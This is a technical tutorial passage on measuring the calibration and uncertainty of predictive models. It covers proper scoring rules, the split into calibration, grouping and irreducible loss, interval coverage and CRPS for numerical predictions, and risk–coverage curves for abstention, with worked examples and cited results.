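A single threshold only tests which side of t a probability falls on. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. Testing the probability itself requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q cannot expect a better score by stating anything other than q. It is strictly proper if the forecaster should expect a worse score for stating anything else. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards. Machine learning papers usually treat them as losses, where lower is better, as do the formulas below.

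The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the forecast p, and it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome, and it stays in the expected score even for a forecaster who knows q exactly.

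The log score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has zero slope only at p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

Other sensible-looking formulas, such as the absolute error |p − y|, fail the test. If q = 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster who believes 70% should report 100%. Gneiting and Raftery found the same effect when they tuned the spread of some overconfident air-pressure forecasts. Four proper scores were best when the spread was widened by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, while two improper ones were best when it was shrunk to a twentieth or less.

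Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. If q = 0.7, reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 1 leads to the same prediction and the same accuracy, so a forecaster gains nothing by honestly reporting 0.7.

A forecaster minimizes the expected average of a strictly proper score over a test set by stating the true probabilities, whatever the sample size. Such scores therefore do not reward vague forecasts, as Hartline and colleagues found ECE does.

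The Brier score and the threshold penalty are more closely related than they look. Multiply the threshold scores by 1 − t and then add t, which changes no decisions. A right answer now earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t. Suppose a model with confidence p answers at every threshold below p and abstains at every threshold above it. With y = 1 for a right answer, its average reward over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is

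p·y + (1 − p²)/2 = ½ · [1 + y − (p − y)²]

Averaged over many questions, this equals (1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2. The Brier score therefore summarizes how well a model would do if its users' threshold weren't known in advance.

The accuracy term matters when a model chooses its own answers. A language model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect Brier score of 0. A Brier score on a model's confidence should therefore always be reported with the model's accuracy. For models that may abstain, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly recommends a threshold score together with the abstention rate and a strictly proper score on the answers the model gives.

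### What each score does to a confident error

The two scores differ most when a model is nearly certain and wrong:

| Probability given to the wrong answer | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Between forecasts of 99% and 100%, the Brier score hardly changes, while the log score can grow without limit. The difference follows from a theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Schervish. Under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of threshold scores like the one above. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how much weight to give different users,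 and the log score gives more weight to people who act only when they are almost sure.

The three forecasters show how much can depend on this choice:

| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Careful | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Blunt | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | infinite |

The careful forecaster ranks first under both scores, but the order of the other two differs. The blunt forecaster's good sorting easily outweighs some false certainty under the Brier score, but it can't under the log score, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

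For data far from the training set, the log score has an advantage over the Brier score because it penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily. In the earlier example, a model is 99% confident but right only 10% of the time in a region with 1% of the test data. That region adds about 0.009 to the average Brier score and 0.04 to the average log score. If the model's confidence there were 99.99%, the Brier contribution would still be about 0.009, but the log contribution would double to 0.08. A region's contribution to the Brier score can't exceed its share of the test data, and the same limit applies to ECE.

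However, a few predictions can dominate the log score. Gneiting and Raftery call its penalty for low-probability events "harsh" and say the score is highly sensitive to extreme cases. If an event occurs that the model assigned zero probability, the average becomes infinite. They mention a proposal to leave out the most extreme scores before averaging. That seems a bad idea on unfamiliar data, because the extreme scores are the confident errors that the test is supposed to find. Reporting both scores, and checking how much of the log score comes from its worst few predictions, loses less information.

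The multiclass Brier score sums the squared differences across all classes. For two classes, this sum is twice the yes-or-no version, so published Brier scores for identical forecasts can differ by a factor of two.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

A proper score reflects every kind of error in a forecast, so it does not show which kind is present. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and resolution (how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones). The Brier score can therefore improve even if calibration does not.

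We can take the score apart, however. For yes-or-no events, statisticians already knew how to split the Brier score into terms for calibration (which they call reliability) and resolution when Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the result for strictly proper scores to outcomes with any finite number of values. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a version with three parts. Let S be the probability that the model states for an input and Q the true probability for that input. Let C be the average of Q over all inputs that receive the same S. For the Brier score,

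E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The identity follows from writing S − Y as (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y), squaring it and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because the mean of Y for each input is Q, and the mean of Q among inputs with the same S is C. The log score splits the same way, with a different measure of distance in place of the squared differences.

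Suppose a model states 0.7 for everyone in two equally large groups, and the true rates are 0.6 and 0.8. The average true rate is 0.7, so:

- The calibration loss is (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0.
- The grouping loss is ½ · (0.7 − 0.6)² + ½ · (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01.
- The irreducible loss is ½ · (0.6 × 0.4) + ½ · (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.20.

The total is 0.21. A model that distinguished the groups would assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and score 0.20. The difference looks trivial only because the score squares the error, which is ten percentage points for every prediction.

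Recalibration methods such as temperature scaling convert each stated probability into a new one, so two inputs that both got 0.7 will still share a probability afterwards, even if their true rates differ. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that such a conversion never lowers the grouping loss, which is the loss due to these differences, and raises it if two stated probabilities with different true rates are converted to the same new one.

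### Measuring grouping loss from below

Nobody can calculate grouping loss directly, because Q is unknown and most inputs have only one outcome, but it is possible to prove that some exists. If the people who got 0.7 fall into two regions, and 60% of one region and 80% of the other have the condition, then the true probabilities cannot all be 0.7. The variance of the regional rates around their average is a lower bound on the grouping loss. In this example the bound is the full 0.01. If each region were instead a three-to-one mixture of the two groups, the rates would be 0.65 and 0.75 and the bound only 0.0025.

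The procedure that Perez-Lebel and colleagues use for neural networks has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions into fifteen bins by confidence, and split the labelled data in half.
2. In each bin, use one half to fit a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions where the network's accuracy differs. The tree works on the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that describes each input.
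3. Measure the accuracy in each region on the other half, so that the tree cannot profit from chance patterns in its own data.
4. Calculate the variance of the regional accuracies within each bin, and subtract two corrections.

Without the corrections, estimates of grouping loss are too high. In a region with 30 examples and a true accuracy of 0.7, the measured accuracy has a sampling variance of 0.21/30 = 0.007, nearly as large as the 0.01 in the example, so uncorrected estimates show grouping loss even where there is none. Binning also inflates the estimate, because a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains different stated probabilities whose true rates ought to differ.

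Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to 27 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. On new photographs of the same kind, the estimated bound was never above 0.003. On ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of ImageNet objects depicted as paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.055. They also tested how BART, a language model, sorted questions by topic, separately for five topics it had trained on and five it had not.

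| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | Grouping loss after recalibration (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, photographs | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT L-16, photographs | 79.7% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ViT L-16, renditions | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
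| BART, unseen topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

ConvNeXt Tiny's calibration loss was lower on the renditions than on the photographs, so a calibration test alone would suggest that its confidence was at least as reliable after the shift as before. But its grouping loss rose from almost nothing to at least 0.036. Even if that figure counts both outcomes, which would make it double the yes-or-no version, the network's true chance of being right typically differed by 13 percentage points or more from the average for predictions made with the same confidence.

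The last column shows recalibration under about the most favourable conditions possible. It used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated probabilities to observed rates, with labels from the shifted data themselves. On the renditions, this cut every network's calibration loss to 0.001 or less but left the grouping loss unchanged.

The mix of test data also affects the result. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a bound of 0.030 for ConvNeXt Large on photographs they had corrupted with artificial snow, but only 0.016 when each photograph had one of nineteen corruptions at random. Most of the other networks showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that errors from different corruptions partly cancel out, which is a reason to report each kind of shift separately.

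The bound can be low even when a model is poorly calibrated for some groups, because the tree may have missed the groups that matter. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, when about 5,000 people were born, and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. The overall calibration curve lay close to the diagonal, but while calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss was only 0.002, perhaps because those groups were small, or because the tree did not separate them. When people can name the groups they care about, checking each one directly is safer than relying on the bound. Each group can also be recalibrated separately, which ordinary recalibration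 cannot do, and Chen and colleagues improved the scores this way.

### When the new data are harder to predict

The irreducible loss depends on the data, not the model, so it can differ between familiar and unfamiliar data. Comparing a model's scores on the two is therefore risky, although most people want to make that comparison.

The constant forecaster's score can improve after a move even as calibration gets worse. In the city with rain on 30% of days, forecasts of 30% have a Brier score of 0.21, all of it irreducible if rain there is pure chance. In the city with rain on 10% of days, the same forecasts are 20 percentage points too high, but their Brier score improves to (0.3 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.13, and their log score improves from 0.61 to 0.44. A colleague who moves from the first city to one with rain on half of all days, and forecasts 50% there, stays calibrated but sees the Brier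 score worsen from 0.21 to 0.25.

The two groups with true rates of 0.6 and 0.8 give a subtler example. Suppose the model still states 0.7 for everyone, but all the new inputs come from one group:

| New inputs | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Only the 0.6 group | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
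| Only the 0.8 group | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

In all three rows, the model's probabilities are off by ten percentage points for everyone. The new mix turns grouping loss into calibration loss, as at the second hospital in the cancer example, but their sum stays at 0.01. All of the change in the Brier score, whether up or down, comes from the irreducible part.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the general rule that the expected score equals the discrepancy between the model's predictions and the distribution that supplies the test data, plus the dispersion of those data. Only the discrepancy measures the model's error, and the score alone cannot separate it from the dispersion. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from a model with perfect probabilities on noisy data or from a poor model on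 data with almost no noise.

The simplest way around the problem is to compare two models on the same data. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the city with rain on 10% of days, a local forecaster who predicts 10% scores 0.09 and the newcomer scores 0.13. The gap of 0.04 is the newcomer's calibration loss. In general, the gap is the difference between the two models' combined calibration and grouping losses.

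This works only if both models are forecasting the same event. If two classifiers choose different classes for the same photograph, "the answer is right" is a different event for each, with its own irreducible loss. Scoring their full lists of class probabilities against the true class avoids this problem.

A rival model also limits how much of a bad score can be attributed to the data. If a model trained on the new data scores 0.15 there and the old model scores 0.22, then at least 0.07 of the old model's loss was avoidable, give or take sampling error. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.15 was avoidable.

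When there is no rival, a simple reference forecast can stand in for one. Weather forecasters use skill scores, which for a loss with a best possible value of 0 take the form

skill = 1 − (model's score) / (reference's score)

The reference forecast is usually the base rate. In the original city, the careful forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.21 = 0.57, and the constant forecaster has a skill of 0. After the move, the constant forecaster's skill falls to 1 − 0.13/0.09 = −0.44, even though its raw Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.13.

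The skill score reveals the change only because its reference uses the new city's base rate. If the reference used the old rate of 30%, the skill would still be 0, as if nothing had changed. Reports of skill scores on shifted data should therefore state where the reference came from. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

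A base rate is also a crude guide to how predictable the data are. Suppose it rains on half of all days in two towns. In one, the morning's air pressure determines whether it rains, and in the other, rain is random. The base-rate reference scores 0.25 in both, but the best possible forecaster has a skill of 1 in the first town and 0 in the second. A drop in skill may therefore still mean only that the new data are noisier.

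Repeated labels can sometimes show how much of the loss is irreducible. If each input has two independent labels, the irreducible loss is half the rate at which they disagree. For example, if two doctors disagree on 10% of a set of scans, the irreducible loss in predicting a doctor's label is about 0.05. If a model's Brier score on that set is 0.20, the remaining 0.15 is due to the model's error. This method requires an outcome that can be observed more than once for the same input, which excludes outcomes such as whether a patient survived heart surgery.

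## Checking intervals and distributions for numerical predictions

Most proxies that people optimize predict a number, such as a molecule's binding strength or a car's drag. A predicted number is almost never exactly right, so counting right answers can't show whether the model is calibrated. Instead, a model can predict a distribution for each input, most often a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the model is calibrated, the true values should look like random draws from these distributions.

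### Interval coverage and the probability integral transform

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the central 95% prediction interval runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ. Interval coverage is the fraction of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. If 95% intervals contain only 80% of the true values, they are too narrow and the model is overconfident. With 100 independent test points, the coverage of perfect 95% intervals has a standard error of about two percentage points, so 92% coverage would not be strong evidence of overconfidence.

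Prediction intervals that are calibrated at one confidence level can be miscalibrated at another. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the absolute gap between observed and stated coverage over several levels. It also reports a signed version, which shows whether the intervals are mostly too narrow or too wide, although gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

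The probability integral transform, or PIT, covers all levels at once. It is the probability that the model gave to values at or below the true value y:

PIT = F(y)

where F is the predicted cumulative distribution. If a model predicts a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is 8, the PIT is 0.84. For a calibrated model, a tenth of the PIT values should lie between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, which makes their histogram flat. A U-shaped histogram often means that the predicted distributions are too narrow, because too many true values land in the tails. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope means that the predictions are biased. A U shape can also appear when the widths are right but the predictions are too high for half the inputs and too low for the other half.

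### How a forecaster can pass without looking at the input

A flat PIT histogram is weak evidence of a good forecast. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 days. Each day has a state, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is that state plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The ideal forecaster sees the state and predicts a bell curve centered on it. The climatological forecaster ignores the state and every day predicts the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. Both forecasters produced flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively.

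The climatological forecaster passes because coverage is averaged over all days, and its single distribution is correct for all days taken together. It is like forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning. On days when the state is 2, its 90% interval contains the outcome only 63% of the time, so a shift towards such days would lower its coverage towards 63%.

The two forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated the predicted distributions are. The usual measure is the average interval width or the average σ. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were 3.29 wide and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. Sharpness depends only on the predictions, so a model can have very narrow intervals and still be badly wrong.

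Another simulated forecaster passed only because its errors offset one another. It assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are always half a unit too high, another's are always half a unit too low, and the third's are centred correctly but state a standard deviation of 1.3 when the true figure is 1. Their 90% intervals should cover about 86%, 86% and 97% of outcomes, respectively, but the combined coverage in the simulation was 89.5%. The combined histogram was also almost flat, even though none of the students is calibrated.

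A stricter condition would catch the students. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call it auto-calibration: whenever the model predicts a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow must have that distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is ordinary calibration. For numbers, a model may never predict the same distribution twice, and Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check. Threshold calibration is more practical. An evaluator picks a value t, converts each prediction into a probability that the outcome is at most t, and draws a reliability diagram. Checking every threshold would take many diagrams, but a chemist who plans to discard all molecules below a certain binding strength mainly needs the one for that strength.

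Even auto-calibration would not catch the climatological forecaster, whose single distribution does match the outcomes that follow it.

### How nearby points hide distant ones

A model's prediction intervals can have the right coverage overall even if they miss most of the points far from the training data. Suppose 90% of test points lie near the training data and 10% lie far away. If the model's 90% intervals cover 99% of the near points and 9% of the far ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90.

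Standardized residuals can fail in the same way. A standardized residual, which physicists call a pull, is the error divided by the stated standard deviation:

z = (y − μ) / σ

For a calibrated bell curve, these residuals average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A common summary is the z-RMS, the square root of the average z². It is above 1 when errors are larger than the model's σ implies and below 1 when they are smaller. Suppose 90% of the test points are near the training data, with a typical error of half of σ, and 10% are far away, with a typical error of 2.78 times σ. The z-RMS is √(0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 7.75) = 1. If the errors are bell-shaped, the 95% intervals cover practically all of the near points but only 52% of the far ones. Overall coverage is 95.2%, so it and the z-RMS both look excellent. In this case, checking the 50% intervals too would expose the problem, because they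 would cover 76% of the points.

Haußmann and colleagues compared calibration inside and outside the training range in a small experiment. They trained four methods on a one-dimensional function, using data from a limited range: a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training points; a Bayesian neural network; an ensemble whose members repel each other during training; and a network with conformal intervals, whose width depends on errors on held-out data. Inside the training range, all four had close to the stated coverage. When the test included points beyond that range, coverage clearly departed from the stated levels for all four, and the pulls spread out.

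### The Gaussian log score and the CRPS

A score for numerical predictions should penalize both false certainty and needless vagueness. The log score is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the true value. For a bell curve, this is

log score = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term grows as σ grows, and the second grows when the error is large compared with σ.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

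CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the predicted distribution. The first form takes the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x" and adds it up over every x. If the prediction is a single number with no spread, the CRPS is simply the absolute error. For a bell curve it works out as

CRPS = σ · [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

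where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Both scores are strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and lower is better for both.

Take a prediction that turns out to be wrong by 3 units:

| Stated σ | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 448.6 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 5.42 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 3.27 | 2.69 |

Under the log score, the penalty is about 5.4 for a stated standard deviation of 1 and about 2.5 for one of 3. Of the values in the table, σ = 3 has the smallest penalty under both scores. The log score penalises the overconfident prediction (σ = 1) more than the far too vague one (σ = 10), while the CRPS does the reverse. However overconfident a prediction is, its CRPS cannot exceed the absolute error, which is 3 here, but its log score can grow without limit, as it can for yes-or-no forecasts. One prediction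 like the first row among a thousand adds about 0.45 to the average log score.

The log score also depends on the units. Measuring in millimetres instead of metres adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to every score, which is another reason to compare models on the same data.

In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, both scores revealed differences that did not appear in the PIT histograms. The average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for the forecaster with three students and 0.78 for the climatological forecaster. The students were miscalibrated but scored better than the calibrated climatological forecaster because they used the day's state.

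### Plotting by distance and cutting gaps

Plotting coverage against distance from the training data shows directly where intervals fail. To make the plot, an evaluator measures how far each test input is from its nearest training inputs, sorts the test inputs into groups from nearest to farthest, and calculates coverage, z-RMS and average σ for each group. In the example above, coverage would fall from 99% to 9% along the plot. The result depends on the measure of distance. For instance, distances between a network's internal features can be small for an unfamiliar input if the network represents it much like a familiar one. The results for each group are also averages, and the candidate that a search selects may not be typical of its group.

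Many datasets contain few distant points, but a tester can create some by withholding data. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced gap splits for this purpose in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They sorted a dataset by one input, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. They repeated this for each of the other inputs.

Their main target was mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that treats the uncertainty in each network weight as independent of the others. On ordinary random splits, the two best methods were this one and a linearized Laplace approximation, which accounts for dependence between weights. On the gap splits of two datasets, energy and naval, the mean-field method did about as badly as a non-Bayesian network. That network's average log score was dozens or even hundreds of points worse than the Laplace method's.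 This failure could not show up on random splits, because they leave training points all around the test points.

Foong and colleagues explain the failure by proving that, for a network with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. A convex curve cannot rise between two points to a value above both, so the network cannot be more uncertain in a gap between data than at both edges of the gap. Making individual weights more uncertain would not help, because it would also disturb the fit where there are data.

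*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) cuts gaps only along inputs that correlate strongly with the outcome, because a model need not be less certain in a gap along an input that does not affect the outcome. A gap has data on both sides, whereas an optimizer searching for a record value often moves past the edge of the data. Withholding the highest or lowest values of an input is closer to that situation. Seligmann and colleagues prefer shifts that arise in real use to artificial splits, but they had only one large regression task of that kind, estimating wealth in African regions from satellite images.

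### Engineering surrogates: cars, wings and crashes

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA used three datasets to apply most of these checks to surrogates, neural networks that replace slow engineering simulations. For the first dataset, they trained networks on 3,252 fastback cars, which have a sloping rear, to predict the air pressure and friction on each car's surface. They then tested the networks on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars, whose upright rear differs most from a fastback's.

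One study compared three ways of estimating uncertainty: a network with a Gaussian process as its last stage, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and an ensemble of five networks. The Gaussian process version also learned the typical size of its remaining errors and added this to its variance, while the other two used only the spread of their predictions.

They then multiplied each method's standard deviations by a constant for each of the four outputs. Each constant was the z-RMS on another 100 fastbacks, which brought the z-RMS on those cars to exactly 1.

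| | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, fastbacks, before rescaling | 90.0% | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, after rescaling | 94.9% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Coverage on estate cars, after rescaling | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Rise in pressure error from fastbacks to estates | 24% | 18% | 35% |
| Rise in stated σ for pressure | 4% | 3% | 11% |

Rescaling worked very well on new fastbacks. On estate cars, the ensemble's coverage degraded least, yet its pressure errors grew by 35% while its predicted uncertainty grew by only 11%. Coverage probably looks better because it is averaged over all four outputs, and friction errors grew much less than pressure errors.

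Tangsali and colleagues summarize the last two rows with a growth ratio:

growth ratio = (σ_new / σ_familiar) / (error_new / error_familiar)

A ratio of 1 means that uncertainty rose in proportion to error. On estate cars it was 0.84 for the Gaussian process, 0.87 for dropout and 0.82 for the ensemble. Multiplying every σ by a single factor s cannot repair this, because s cancels in σ_new / σ_familiar. Rescaling also leaves the order of the σ values unchanged, so a model that gives the worse of two predictions a smaller σ will still do so. A larger factor could restore coverage on estate cars, but only by making the intervals for fastbacks too wide.

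The second dataset had a harder shift. Networks learned the airflow around wing sections at angles between about −2.5° and 12.5°, then predicted it for angles up to 2.5° beyond either end. After rescaling on familiar angles, the z-RMS on the new ones was 4.66 for the Gaussian process and 2.05 for dropout, with growth ratios of 0.70 and 0.77. This test did not include an ensemble. Dropout's smaller z-RMS partly reflects its poor accuracy. Its average error on familiar angles was already about twice the Gaussian process's, so it had less room to get worse.

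The third dataset consisted of simulated car crashes, with no deliberate shift and only seven held-out runs. For points around the driver and front passenger, rescaled 95% intervals covered 93.3% of displacements for the Gaussian process and 98.1% for dropout. But the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large in two of the runs as in the other five, even though its predicted uncertainty was the same. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large in those two runs, but its uncertainty was 17% lower.

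The crash data also show that rescaling can improve the size of uncertainty estimates without fixing their ranking. Across the whole car, the distance-based part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty had a z-RMS of 4.70 before rescaling and 1.24 after it, almost the same as dropout's 1.22. However, its rank correlation with the actual error was −0.10, compared with 0.35 for dropout. Using the distance-based estimate to decide which predictions to double-check would have been slightly worse than choosing at random.

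An optimizer would usually work with a single number calculated from predictions at many points, such as a car's total drag, and good intervals at each point do not guarantee a good interval for that number. If the predictions at 10,000 points each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 when the errors are independent, but 1 when every point shares the same error. Tangsali and colleagues calculated drag separately from each ensemble member's complete prediction, which preserves shared errors, and got a standard deviation 15 to 22 times the one they got by assuming independence. Even then, the relation between the stated uncertainty in drag and the actual error was too inconsistent to say which method was best.

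## Testing abstention with risk–coverage curves

Many systems can pass a doubtful case to a person or to a slower, more reliable method. In selective prediction, the model answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. This works well only if the model is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong, which is a separate property from calibration. For the car-crash surrogates, rescaling corrected the size of the uncertainty estimates but not how they ranked the inputs.

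The threshold penalty for wrong answers tests only one threshold, and someone has to choose how large the penalty for each error should be. A risk–coverage curve shows results at every threshold without requiring that choice.

### Drawing the curve

Coverage is the fraction of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. For a threshold t and n inputs,

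coverage(t) = (inputs with confidence ≥ t) / n

selective risk(t) = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ t) / (inputs with confidence ≥ t)

If the model answers nothing, the selective risk is undefined. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) warns against recording it as zero, because that would make a useless system look perfect.

To draw the curve, sort the inputs from most to least confident, accept them one at a time and recalculate the risk after each. Suppose a model answers five questions and, in order of confidence, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

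| Answers accepted | Coverage | Newest answer | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | right | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | right | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | wrong | 1/3 |
| 4 | 80% | right | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | wrong | 2/5 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, about 0.197, and lower is better. The best possible order puts all three right answers first, which gives risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5 and an area of 0.13. A random order has an expected risk of 2/5 at every coverage, so its expected area is 0.4.

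Ties in confidence are especially common with language models, which often output the same round number for many answers. If tied answers are sorted by their position in a file, the area under the curve can depend on that arbitrary order. Gogulapati avoids this by averaging over all possible orders of the tied answers. A confidence threshold accepts or rejects tied answers together, so a real system may be unable to reach some points on the curve.

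For numerical predictions, the average error of the accepted predictions can replace the fraction of wrong answers.

### Ranking without calibration, and calibration without ranking

Only the order of the confidences affects the curve. Squaring every confidence, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves the curve unchanged but can ruin calibration. A model that is 99% confident in each of its right answers and 98% confident in each of its wrong ones has the best possible curve, even if half its answers are wrong. The constant forecaster, by contrast, has no calibration error but a flat curve.

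The curve is also sensitive to grouping loss. The model that assigned 0.7 to two groups with true rates of 0.6 and 0.8 has an expected accuracy of only 70% if it answers half the inputs. A model that distinguished the groups would answer the 0.8 group first and reach 80%.

It follows that ordinary recalibration does little for abstention. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, bound the gap between a model's accuracy at each coverage and that of a perfect order by a sum of five terms. These are randomness in the labels, the limits of the model, ranking error, sampling noise, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function cannot reduce the ranking error. (Temperature scaling can reorder a few inputs when there are more than two classes, because the top probability also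 depends on how the other classes share the rest.)

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compared the two goals directly by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, with three different rewards. The first depended only on whether the answer was right. The second also subtracted the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. The third, which they designed, rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones by an amount that grew with the answer's confidence rank. They trained all three versions on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested them on HotPotQA and six other question sets.

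| Reward | ECE, HotPotQA | AURC, HotPotQA | ECE, other sets | AURC, other sets | Accuracy of most confident 10%, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 59.1% |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 52.6% |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 53.5% |
| Selection | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 62.0% |

(The paper prints the 0.28 with a minus sign, but ECE cannot be negative.)

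The calibration reward cut ECE on HotPotQA from 0.57 to 0.05, but the selection reward gave a better risk–coverage curve. On the other datasets, the model trained for calibration had a much lower ECE than the untrained one but a slightly worse curve. Its most confident tenth of answers was slightly less accurate than its most confident half (53.5% against 55.3%), so raising the confidence threshold would not have improved accuracy. ECE alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that calibration training made the model better at choosing which unfamiliar questions to answer.

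### What else affects the area

AURC mixes the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the model. In a large sample, a classifier with accuracy a and a perfect order has an area of

1 − a + a ln a

For an accuracy of 70%, this is 0.05. A classifier that is 95% accurate, with completely random confidences, also has an area of 0.05.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the comparison. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that accuracy should count when two systems make different predictions. They took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 images and made a worse copy by turning its 300 least confident correct answers into errors. The copy is no more accurate than the original at any threshold. But its failure AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, rose from 93.7% to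 98.1%, because the added errors all had low confidence. AURC got 38% worse, which correctly reflects the copy's lower accuracy.

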